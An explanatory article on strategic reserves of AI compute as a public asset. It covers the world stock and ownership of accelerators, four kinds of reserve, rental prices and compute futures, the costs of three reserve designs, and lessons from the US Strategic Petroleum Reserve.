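# Strategic reserves of compute as a public asset and policy instrument

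## What is a strategic reserve of compute?

A strategic reserve of compute is compute that a government owns, or has a right to use, for purposes it sets in advance. Compute here means the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, along with the chips and data centres that supply it. The idea is based on the reserves of oil and grain that governments keep in case supply is interrupted or harvests are poor. Since about 2020, officials, companies and researchers have proposed that states hold compute in a similar way.

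The term "strategic reserve of compute" covers several different proposals. Under some, a government would call on other people's machines in an emergency. Under others, it would buy machines for its own agencies, share computing time among researchers, or give each citizen a personal allowance. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about what compute is, how much of it exists and who holds it today.

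### What compute is

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first sold for drawing the images in video games. The arithmetic inside an AI model consists mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time, so a GPU finishes it far faster than an ordinary processor, which works largely in sequence. Buyers join accelerators into clusters, in which a fast network lets thousands of chips work on a single problem. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the growth of AI, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that run accelerators and share a hardware owner or operator.

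The usual unit for renting and sharing out compute is the GPU-hour, one accelerator working for one hour. A researcher who needs 24,000 GPU-hours can use 1,000 accelerators for a day or 100 for ten days. Because chips differ greatly in speed, world totals need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the accelerators that the main designers have delivered, counts in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It converts each chip by dividing its peak speed at basic operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from specification sheets, and performance on real work can differ.

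Compute has two broad uses, training and inference. Training builds a model by having a large cluster process a vast body of data, often for weeks, and adjust the model's internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Training a leading model usually requires many thousands of accelerators in constant communication, while inference can be spread over scattered sites. A government with ten small data centres could therefore run a capable model for its hospitals and tax offices but would struggle to train one. Demand for inference is large. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

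### How much exists and who holds it

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold accelerators with the combined power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Installation takes months, so the equivalent of perhaps 16 million H100s was running. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth of raw computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year, a rate that would turn 20 million into roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, although it grew much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. A government that bought 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have held 0.5% of the world's stock. If the stock grew 2.6 times over the next year, the same chips would make up about 0.2% of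 it.

Much of the new capacity goes into a few very large sites. These supply frontier compute, meaning the largest clusters, able to train or widely deploy the most capable models of their time. As of November, the largest site by power capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and the AI developer Anthropic uses. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which the company SpaceXAI owns in Memphis, Tennessee, can draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, can draw 824. San Diego draws about 800 on average. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. The record in September 2024 was 100,000, by Epoch AI's count.

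These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI believes its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is too wide a margin to tell whether New Carlisle draws more power than Colossus 2. The rise in scale is far larger than these errors and is continuing. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

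Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Compute is also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

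OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of compute, but they own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, especially for DeepMind and Meta, but the five together probably used less than half of the compute then running. Much of the rest served other cloud customers or ran the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see. A planner who needed to borrow machines in an emergency might well start with the advertising systems, since pausing them would do the public little harm.

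Cost explains much of the concentration. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, excluding the server, network and building. By its figures, the New Carlisle campus represents about $35 billion of capital. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and the world's annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion. The companies that can raise such sums mostly have search, advertising or cloud businesses that can use new chips immediately. Even they are stretched, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the five largest owners' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year.

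Universities and other research institutions lack the money to buy a leading cluster or rent large numbers of GPUs. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) attribute the high price of chips to strong demand and to a supply chain that relies on a few specialised firms, such as Nvidia, which designs many of the leading chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation, which makes them.

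The public sector was not always so far behind. US defence agencies paid for much of the development of the first supercomputers (Davies and Vipra, *Computing Commons*, 2025), and national laboratories used them for scientific and military work. AI shifted the balance towards companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

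### Four questions that separate the proposals

Anyone who proposes a compute reserve has to settle who owns the capacity, who may draw on it, what triggers its use and who pays. Proposals fall into four kinds based on these choices, with typical terms as follows.

| Kind of reserve | Who owns the capacity? | Who may draw on it? | What triggers its use? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency capacity | Mostly companies, universities and laboratories | Teams that the government selects | An agreed event, such as an epidemic | The government, or owners who donate time |
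| Mission capacity | The government, or a contractor working for it | Defence, intelligence and other agencies | Nothing: agencies use it every day | Agency budgets |
| Shared research compute | Government, universities and companies | Researchers, and sometimes start-ups | A successful application | Research budgets and company donations |
| Citizens' endowment | Companies or a public body | Every citizen | The calendar: a regular allowance | Taxpayers or AI companies |

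Emergency capacity is mainly callable capacity, meaning compute that others own and normally use but must hand over when an agreed trigger is met. The National Strategic Computing Reserve, which US officials outlined in a 2021 blueprint, would enlist computer owners before a crisis so that they could respond quickly. Such a scheme costs the government little in years without an emergency. Its weak point is the trigger, because an owner with paying customers has a strong incentive to dispute a vague one.

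Mission capacity is computing power for work that a state does all the time and may not want to run on someone else's machines. OpenAI has argued for a national reserve of computing power that would operate for the government's own benefit. This is a reserve in the sense of a nature reserve, which its owner keeps for one use, and the machines are not expected to stand idle.

Shared research compute is the most common form in practice. It is a type of public compute, which Davies and Vipra define loosely as initiatives that use government funds to give particular groups access to computing resources. The government may own the machines or give out vouchers for commercial clouds. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource combines time on federal supercomputers with donations from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves put its capacity in 2025 at the equivalent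 of roughly 5,000 H100s, about one three-hundredth of Colossus 2's current capacity. They also call CalCompute, a cluster that California has proposed for researchers and start-ups, a "public AI compute reserve". Both are meant to provide everyday access, so "reserve" here does not mean a stock for emergencies.

A citizens' endowment would give each person a compute entitlement, a right to a set amount of compute or AI use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a version called universal basic compute, in which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. If the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 were divided evenly among some eight billion people, each person would get about 17 GPU-hours per year. That is too little to train a leading model, but the holder could use it for inference, sell it, or pool it with other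 people's shares. The value of an endowment would therefore depend heavily on whether the rules allowed selling and pooling.

The boundaries are blurry. One government data centre could run tax software by day and research jobs by night, and a single cloud contract could cover both routine agency work and emergencies. The four questions then apply separately to each block of capacity, because different people may control the same chips under different conditions.

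### A public supercomputer that is always busy

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee houses Frontier, the first exascale supercomputer, meaning it can perform at least a quintillion calculations per second. The Department of Energy owns it, and scientists apply for time on it through a programme called INCITE. Suppose successful applicants have filled every hour of the coming year, as the laboratory would want for such an expensive machine, and then an epidemic begins. Health officials need a million GPU-hours within a week to screen possible drugs.

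The machine is public, but all its hours are already allocated. Unless someone has decided in advance whose work will be interrupted, officials have to bargain with the laboratory while the disease spreads. Public ownership helps because no company can refuse them or raise its price. But it only lets them take time from other users, and they need a procedure that settles who declares the emergency, which jobs stop, how quickly they stop, and whether the displaced scientists get their hours back.

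The government could reserve emergency capacity on Frontier in two ways. It could leave a tenth of the machine idle and lose about a tenth of the research it would otherwise support every year, whether or not an emergency came. Or it could give every hour to science on the condition that emergency work takes priority. The priority rule has almost no effect on research until someone invokes it, and then some researchers' projects stop. It works only for jobs that can pause safely, so the laboratory would have to save their progress and test the handover in advance.

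A machine in constant use can still count as mission capacity. The Department of Energy's laboratories also simulate nuclear weapons, and a supercomputer that did nothing else might never have a spare hour. It would still count, because the government bought it for the mission that keeps it busy.

A government can also hold a reserve without owning any chips. A contract might oblige a cloud company to release 50,000 accelerators within a day of a declared emergency, and those accelerators would count as a reserve even though the company still owned them. Leading private developers already get computing power through contracts of this general sort. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI data centre, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The terms a government got would depend on the market when it signed. Epoch AI reported in May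 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. A company that can already lease every accelerator it owns will charge a lot for a promise to take some back from its customers.

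## Can computing power be stored?

A cloud company cannot save up GPU-hours to meet such a promise. An accelerator that stands idle today does not run twice as fast tomorrow, so the idle hour is lost, but a barrel of oil can sit in an underground cavern for years and still burn. Economists would call the accelerators a stock, which accumulates until someone uses it. The GPU-hours they produce are a flow, which arrives at a rate, as wages and river water do.

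In August 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, asked the public whether compute is storable. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites electric power as a precedent, since consumers must use it as they need it. It also quotes an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi that the chips installed at the end of 2025 yield services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. On those figures, leaving 1% of the world's accelerators idle for a year would waste $4 billion to $13 billion of computing.

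Health officials who need a million GPU-hours within a week during an epidemic need about 6,000 accelerators running continuously. A government that owns 1,000 can supply 168,000 GPU-hours that week, whether the machines ran throughout the previous year or sat idle. The useful measure of a compute reserve is therefore how many GPU-hours it can deliver per day.

The results of computation can be stored, and a trained model or a library of simulated molecules can be reused with little additional computing. If officials can guess before a crisis what they will need to compute, they can do part of the work early. This helps with foreseeable needs, such as screening drugs against known virus families, but much less with surprises.

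GPU-hours cannot be stored, so a government cannot steady their price with a buffer stock, which is a public stock bought when prices are low and sold when they are high. It could buy accelerators during a glut and rent them out during a shortage, but they would age in the meantime.

### How chips age

An accelerator stored in its box barely wears out. After three years it can still do as many calculations per second as when it was new, but by then other buyers have faster ones. Designers release a new generation every 18 to 24 months, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on how exchanges might trade compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Nvidia's B300 chip already accounted for most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100, the leading chip two years earlier, accounted for less than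 10%.

An AI accelerator can evidently do useful work for most of a decade, though by then it sells for very little. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on second-hand GPUs that cost $60 each. Its cost analysis covers a system of 128 V100s, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2017, and puts a new Nvidia B200 at $75,000, including its share of the server and network.

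The H100 has not yet followed that path. Its price rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, according to *AI Token Futures Market*. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), by the GPU rental company Spheron, found cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 this July. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recorded a 40% rise in H100 rents early this year, when demand from AI developers exceeded supply. In July, a firm called Compute Exchange opened a resale market for used H100s and A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

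Scarcity can raise an old chip's rent even as the chip loses value relative to newer ones. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared rents for the B200 with those for the older H200. The B200's hourly premium shrank to $0.28 in November 2025, when supply flooded the market, and had widened to $1.80 by the spring. Tunguz reads the wider gap as a sign of depreciation, because new AI models favour new hardware. When supply catches up, scarcity no longer supports the old chip's rent, but the chip's relative decline remains.

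If a government had bought 1,000 H100s for $40 million at the 2023 peak and left them in their boxes for three years, it might resell them today for $25 million to $35 million, a fairly small loss. But it would also have forgone 26 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, those would have sold for about $53 million before running costs, more than the government paid for the chips.

### Rental prices and compute futures

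A government that wants to rent GPU-hours in a crisis will find the same chip offered at many prices. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of transactions at $2.74 per GPU-hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated this October, gives a range from $1.49 to $6.98. Amazon's cloud business charges $5.97 for Capacity Blocks, which customers pay for in advance to reserve machines for a set period. The differences reflect location, network, service and the length of the commitment. The CFTC believes most of the money changes hands in private contracts whose terms outsiders never see, so even a well-advised government would struggle to tell whether a quote was fair.

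Exchanges want to make these prices public by offering futures, contracts that fix a price today for a later date. CME Group (2026), a large US exchange operator, announced in August that it would list futures on H100 and B200 rents on October 5. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, roughly one chip for one month, and traders could fix prices up to 36 months ahead, according to *The new currency for the AI economy*. At October's transaction price, an H100 contract would be worth about $2,000.

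The launch of CME's compute futures has slipped twice. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives early 2027 as the earliest start, after CME agreed in November to at least 60 more days of review. The CFTC worries that a few large suppliers could manipulate an index built on private deals. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, told the regulator that indexes based on short-term rentals would be cheap to manipulate because few trades take place. Bahou has a stake in the matter because Compute Desk and Nodal Exchange announced a competing futures plan in September, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Bautzer's *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has complained about the long review when the prediction market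 Kalshi already sells a similar product.

In 2014 Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, helped launch a marketplace for spare cloud capacity. According to The Economist (2026), it closed in 2016 because ordinary processors proved too hard to standardise and different clouds too expensive to connect. Today's market is far larger and Nvidia's chips dominate it, which makes standardising easier, but clusters of H100s still differ from one another.

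Storage also links futures prices to current prices. If oil for delivery next year costs much more than oil today, a trader can buy oil now, store it and sell it forward at a profit. Such trading keeps the gap between the two prices within roughly the cost of storage and interest. Nobody can store GPU-hours, so traders can't do the same with compute. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* describes a working paper which concludes that the usual link does not hold for compute and that futures prices reflect expected rents instead. Such prices could help a government judge a long contract, but they would indicate little about how much capacity anyone could supply in an emergency.

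Futures would not supply any capacity either, because CME's contracts settle in cash. If a government held 10,000 of them at $2.74 and the H100 rent doubled in a crisis, it would receive about $20 million, enough to cover the extra cost of renting 10,000 accelerators for a month. It would still have to find owners willing to rent them out, which in a shortage might be harder than finding the money.

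### The shrinking share of a fixed reserve

The nine-month doubling that Epoch AI estimates describes the capacity added each quarter, not the installed total. But a total built up from such additions soon doubles at about the same pace, and Li's growth figure of 2.6 times in a year fits it. If a government buys a reserve once and never adds to it, then:

share after t months = starting share × 2^(−t/9)

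A reserve that starts at 5% of world capacity falls to about 2% after one year, 0.8% after two and 0.3% after three. These figures assume that growth continues at the same pace. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, the share after three years would be 1.25%. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

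To keep its share at 5%, the government would have to buy 5% of the computing power the world adds and replace the chips it retires. World sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a 5% reserve would have begun at 1 million. With world computing power doubling every nine months, the reserve would need another 1.5 million in the first year, 3.8 million in the second and 9.7 million in the third. Newer chips cost less per unit of computing, so spending would rise more slowly than these numbers. Even so, world investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, and 5% of that is nearly $50 billion. The US government and a few others could pay that, but most could not.

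Whether a reserve's shrinking share of total compute matters depends on what the reserve is for. Screening a fixed library of drugs takes the same number of H100-hours in 2029 as in 2026, so a reserve for that job stays adequate as long as the machines work. But the compute needed to train models as capable as the leading companies', or to move the market price by selling GPU-hours, grows as others buy more, so a government with either aim has to keep pace with their purchases.

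### Three designs and what they cost

A government that wants 10,000 H100s within a day of an emergency could buy them and keep them idle. It could buy them for research or routine agency work and interrupt that work when a crisis comes. Or it could pay a cloud company a retainer, a standing fee for the right to call on the machines. The yearly cost of each depends on a few quantities:

- N is the number of accelerators, and A the yearly cost of owning one.
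- W is the value of the normal work that one accelerator does in a year.
- M is the yearly cost of keeping the handover ready, including drills and staff.
- p is the chance of a crisis in any year, and L the loss from interrupting normal work once.
- F is the yearly retainer, and U the price of the hours used in one crisis.

The example assumes a one-in-ten chance each year of a crisis that lasts 30 days, so that 10,000 accelerators would supply 7.2 million GPU-hours.

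| Design | Yearly cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines kept idle | N × A | $100 million |
| Machines in daily use that can be interrupted | N × (A − W) + M + p × L | $9 million |
| Retainer for callable capacity | F + p × U | $28 million |

An idle accelerator costs about $10,000 a year before power and staff. This assumes $30,000 for the card, the middle of July's listings, and another $20,000 for its share of the server, network and building, spread over five years. Cloud companies' accounts commonly spread the cost of a server over five or six years. At that rate, 10,000 idle machines cost $100 million a year, but this understates the loss in a tight market. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, they could have earned $240 million a year if customers had used them continuously.

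The second design looks cheap because the example assumes that normal work is worth what the machines cost (W = A), which leaves only the cost of the emergency role. The example sets M at $5 million and L at twice the rental value of the displaced hours, to allow for lost progress and missed deadlines. L is therefore $39 million per crisis, or $3.9 million in an average year. If the daily work were worth only 80% of the cost of the machines, the total would rise to about $29 million, the same as the retainer. A government that buys accelerators mainly for emergencies and then looks for something to run on them could easily end up in that position.

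The retainer is the hardest option to price because the terms of private contracts are secret. The example assumes that the fee F is 10% of the going rent, or $24 million, and that the government pays the Capacity Blocks price of $5.97 an hour in a crisis, or $43 million per crisis and $4.3 million in an average year. The ranking is sensitive to F. The retainer would cost the same as interrupting machines that the government already keeps busy if the fee were about 2% of rent, and the same as idle machines if it were about 40%.

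More frequent crises narrow the cost gap between the options but don't change their order. With an even chance of a crisis every year, the interruptible machines cost about $25 million, the retainer $46 million and the idle machines still $100 million. Idle machines become the cheapest option only if interrupting other work is extremely costly and no supplier offers a retainer for much less than 40% of rent. With these inputs, the displaced work would have to be worth about $130 per GPU-hour, nearly 50 times October's rent. Some work may be worth that much, such as a system a hospital depends on, but a sensible planner would interrupt something else.

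These sums leave out the risk that a supplier fails to deliver. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a claim on a good that cannot be stored, ages on a known schedule and may not be delivered. A seller might go bankrupt or find it profitable to break the contract, and the government faces less of this risk if it owns the machines. If a crisis pushed rents to $10 an hour, a company bound to sell at $5.97 would gain about $29 million over the month by refusing, so the penalty would have to be larger than that. Even a large penalty would only compensate the government afterwards and would not supply the machines during the crisis.

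A retainer has an advantage over ownership as hardware ages. If the contract specified a share of the company's fleet instead of a number of H100s, the reserve would grow and modernise as the company bought new chips. The fee would grow too, but the government would not be left with old chips.

### What a government could stockpile

Stockpiled accelerators are poor protection against a sudden surge in demand, but better protection against a break in supply. If a war or an embargo stopped shipments from Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of its chips, world capacity would largely stop growing, and the chips in storage would no longer be a shrinking share of it. A modest stock of spare accelerators, with matching memory and network parts, would keep existing clusters running as components failed. The stock would still be costly in the years before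 the break, and officials would have to rotate it by sending older units to working clusters and buying new ones.

The equipment around the chips ages much more slowly. Large electrical transformers, which change the voltage of the power a site draws, last for decades, and buyers have recently waited years for them. The government could stockpile them if it settled on standard designs that fit many sites. Generators also store well if someone tests them and keeps the fuel fresh. A stock of either would shorten the two-year wait for a new data centre, but it would not help in an emergency measured in weeks.

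Secured power, meaning a grid connection and a firm right to draw on it, may be the most valuable item. A government can hold this right even though it cannot easily store the electricity itself. The Decoder's figures, more than 10 gigawatts for about 15 million H100-equivalents, imply roughly 0.7 kilowatts each. A 100-megawatt site could therefore house about 150,000 H100-equivalents of the mix in use at the start of this year, and more with each generation, because newer chips do more work per watt. A fixed number of megawatts would still lose share of world capacity as new sites are built, but more slowly than a fixed number of chips. China is moving towards running its compute and electricity systems together, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* notes that the government's work report now includes coordination of the two.

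If a government kept a building with power and cooling but no chips, other companies waiting for grid connections would object to the unused capacity, and cooling that suits today's racks may not suit those of 2029. In a crisis, the government would also need a place near the front of the chipmaker's queue, which it would have to buy in advance. Leasing the site to a tenant on interruptible terms would solve part of this, but the government would have to move the tenant out when it needed the site.

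Trained staff are the hardest to keep in reserve. Engineers who run large clusters learn by dealing with failed cables, stalled jobs and software that behaves differently on ten thousand chips than on ten. A team looking after idle machines would lose those skills, and the best people would probably leave for companies where they could use them. Staff who run a cluster in daily use stay in practice. If they also rehearse the switch to emergency work a few times a year, much of the $5 million set aside for M in the example would pay for their time.

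## What have strategic oil reserves achieved?

Crude oil is much easier to hold in reserve than accelerators or the engineers who run them. OpenAI has compared its proposed national reserve of computing power to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, where the United States has stored crude oil since 1977.

The reserve grew out of the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when Arab producers cut their output and refused to sell oil to the United States and other supporters of Israel. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* reports that the average price of imported crude tripled between 1973 and 1974. The United States was then using about twice as much oil as it produced. Congress created the reserve in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975 to reduce the harm from future supply interruptions.

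### Caverns, sales and loans

The oil is stored in salt caverns at four sites on the coasts of Texas and Louisiana. Engineers made the caverns by dissolving the salt, and a typical one is about 60 metres wide and 780 metres tall, according to the Department of Energy's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Fact Sheet*. The department's *SPR Quick Facts* lists 61 caverns, with an authorised capacity of 714 million barrels. The stock peaked at 726.6 million barrels in December 2009. According to the department, the government has invested about $25.7 billion, including $20.7 billion for oil.

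Pipelines and marine terminals limit withdrawals to 4.4 million barrels a day, which the caverns can sustain for about 90 days before the rate declines. Oil reaches the market about 13 days after a president decides to release it.

The president can order an emergency sale after finding a severe interruption of energy supply. For lesser shortages, the law caps sales at 30 million barrels over 60 days (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The Department of Energy may also hold test sales of up to 5 million barrels. Congress can order sales without an emergency, and has often done so to raise money.

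In a sale, the department auctions oil to the highest bidders and the government receives cash. Replacing the barrels later requires new funding. In an exchange, the department lends oil to a company, which returns it with extra barrels as interest. After Hurricane Ivan in 2004, five companies borrowed 5.4 million barrels. By the following April they had returned all of them plus 233,924 more, a premium of about 4%.

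The embargo also led oil-consuming countries to create the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974. Each member that imports more oil than it exports must hold stocks equal to 90 days of the previous year's net imports. Governments, special agencies and private firms can hold the oil. In March 2026, according to Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026), members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stockpiles, and industry held another 600 million under government obligation. A government releases industry stocks by lowering the amount companies must keep, which lets them sell the difference.

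### Releases from 1991 to 2026

The Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases* gives volumes for the emergencies up to 2022. The 2026 figure is the amount the president authorised.

| Year | Emergency | US release (million barrels) | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | 17.3 | Sale |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 20.8 | Sale of 11.0, loans of 9.8 |
| 2011 | War in Libya | 30.6 | Sale |
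| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 180 | Sale |
| 2026 | Iran war | 172 | Loans |

In 1991 and 2005, buyers wanted much less oil than the government offered. The government put 33.75 million barrels up for sale during the Gulf War and sold only about half, mainly because bids for high-sulphur crude were low. After Katrina it offered 30 million and sold 11 million.

This year's release is part of the largest in the IEA's history. The Iran war began on 28 February and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. On 11 March all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels a day, so that would replace a lost fifth of oil supply for about three weeks. Later that month the IEA (2026) published a breakdown totalling 426 million barrels: 280 million from public stocks, 119 million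 from industry stocks and 28 million from extra production. Britain, Italy and Spain met their whole shares from industry stocks.

Delivery has been slow. The US was to release its share in about 120 days, but by the start of September, well past that deadline, it had released about 128 million barrels, according to ABC News' *US oil reserve hits 44-year-low amid Iran war, global energy shortage* (2026). IEA members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). In November the IEA said several countries would release another 71 million by the end of February 2027, according to Lenta.ru's *Мировые запасы нефти решили откупорить* (2026).

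The US reserve held 415.4 million barrels just before the war (Energy Factbook, *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, 2026). By the week to 27 November it had fallen to 270.5 million, its lowest level since 1982 (Jeles, *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*, 2026). The Department of Energy promised that borrowers would return about 200 million barrels within a year, roughly 16% more than it planned to lend (*United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil*, 2026).

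### How much releases lower the price

The price of oil fell steeply during the Gulf War, and the Department of Energy attributed part of the fall to its release of reserve oil. Critics instead credited the allies' military success and extra production by other oil exporters. Economists have to estimate what the price would have been without the release to settle such a dispute.

Kilian and Zhou (2019), in *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?*, used monthly data for 1977 to 2018 to build a statistical model of world oil production, world economic activity, the inflation-adjusted price of oil, total crude inventories and the US reserve. Each month's values depend on the previous 24 months of all five. Kilian and Zhou separated the changes in the reserve that market conditions explain from those that reflect a policy decision, which make up about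 55% of the variation. To estimate how the decisions in each episode affected the price, they ran those decisions through the model with all other reserve decisions set to zero.

Strategic reserves have had modest effects on the oil price. The 1991 release lowered it by about 6%, or less than $2 on a $30 barrel. The release after Katrina also lowered it by about 6%, or $3. The 2011 release lowered it by 11%, or $12, though the plausible range runs from 7% to 17.5%. The 2011 dollar figure is larger because the government released more oil and oil then cost $108 a barrel. Over the whole period, reserve policy accounted for about 8% of the variation in the oil price, and swings in world demand accounted for about half.

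In 2000, companies borrowed oil from the reserve to ease a shortage of heating oil, and within eight months the loans had lowered the oil price by about 14%. The companies then had to put the oil back, and by 2004 the price was about 8% higher than it would have been without the loans. If the same happens with this year's loans, returning 200 million barrels will push prices up just as the market recovers. Filling the reserve also costs consumers money. Kilian and Zhou estimate that its expansion between 2001 and 2005 raised the oil price by as much as 21%.

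Kilian and Zhou contrast their method with work by Stevens in 2014 and by Richard Newell and Brian Prest in 2017, which isolates the effect of a release in other ways. Between them, these studies assume a fixed order in which the market and the reserve respond to each other, use purchases and sales that the government scheduled in advance, or measure how futures prices move around an announcement. Kilian and Zhou object that earlier studies estimate the effect of a single release, when real releases come in sequences over several months. They also object to strong assumptions about private companies, which may store more oil when the government sells some. But if traders learn of a release a month before it happens, a monthly model may attribute the early fall in price to other causes, a problem that announcement data avoid. Kilian and Zhou accept that their estimates may therefore be too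 low, particularly for 2011.

The estimates for 2022 are further apart. The US Treasury calculated that the sale would lower petrol prices by $0.38 a gallon, while many other analysts expected about $0.15, according to Visualizing Energy's *Can releases from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve lower energy prices?*. At 42 gallons to the barrel, those figures imply a fall in the oil price of about $16 or $6 a barrel. Prices fell in late 2022 and early 2023. They later rose back towards their earlier levels, largely because the exporters' group OPEC+ cut production, according to EPRINC's *Seeking Price Relief Through SPR Sales*. A government selling from a finite stock can lower the price for some months, but producers can undo the effect by cutting daily output.

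Today's prices don't show what the reserves have achieved either. In September, six months into the largest release ever, petrol cost more than $4 a gallon in the United States and oil briefly passed $92 a barrel, but prices might have been even higher without the release.

### Politics, purchasing and the wrong crude

Presidents are strongly tempted to use the reserve before elections. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has argued for keeping it for rare, major disruptions rather than using it to manage prices. Drawing on one of its workshops, CFR warns that managing prices would hide price signals from consumers and producers and tempt politicians to shield voters from expensive fuel. Defenders of the 2022 and 2026 releases can reply that wars had disrupted supply in both cases. That defense is weaker for the releases that began in November 2021, three months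 before Russia invaded Ukraine. EPRINC describes those releases as an effort to give consumers price relief.

Congress has used the reserve to raise money. Between 2017 and 2023, its budget and spending laws required or approved the sale of about 140 million barrels, by Energy Factbook's count. That is about twice as much as the emergency releases of 1991, 2005 and 2011 combined.

Refilling is harder because it takes an appropriation. When prices collapsed in 2020, President Trump ordered the department to fill the reserve, but Congress did not approve the purchase, according to CFR's history of the reserve. Datta and Amarnath, in *Securing Energy and Stabilizing Prices Through the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, call the buying process clunky and say that purchases affect prices less because they take place outside the main US futures market. They want Congress to set aside at least $4 billion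 so that the department can buy quickly when prices crash, which would protect oil producers as well as consumers. Their proposal is close to the active management that CFR opposes.

The purchasing record looks better over a long period. The department paid an average of $29.70 a barrel, about a third of September's peak price, although that comparison ignores inflation and decades of interest. Energy Factbook estimates that filling all the empty space would cost about $36 billion at August's prices, but Congress has provided about $170 million for purchases since 2025.

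Datta and Amarnath also argue that the reserve holds the wrong kind of oil. In June 2025, 256 million of its 402 million barrels were sour, meaning high in sulphur. US production has shifted towards light, low-sulphur crude from shale, and Datta and Amarnath say the newest refining capacity has shifted the same way. They concede that US refining as a whole still leans towards sour crude. Kilian and Zhou see the mix as a strength, because the department chose it to suit American refineries, many of which cannot make good use of shale oil. Datta and Amarnath's argument is stronger when applied to purchases, because the reserve has too little room for light crude to support shale producers in a slump.

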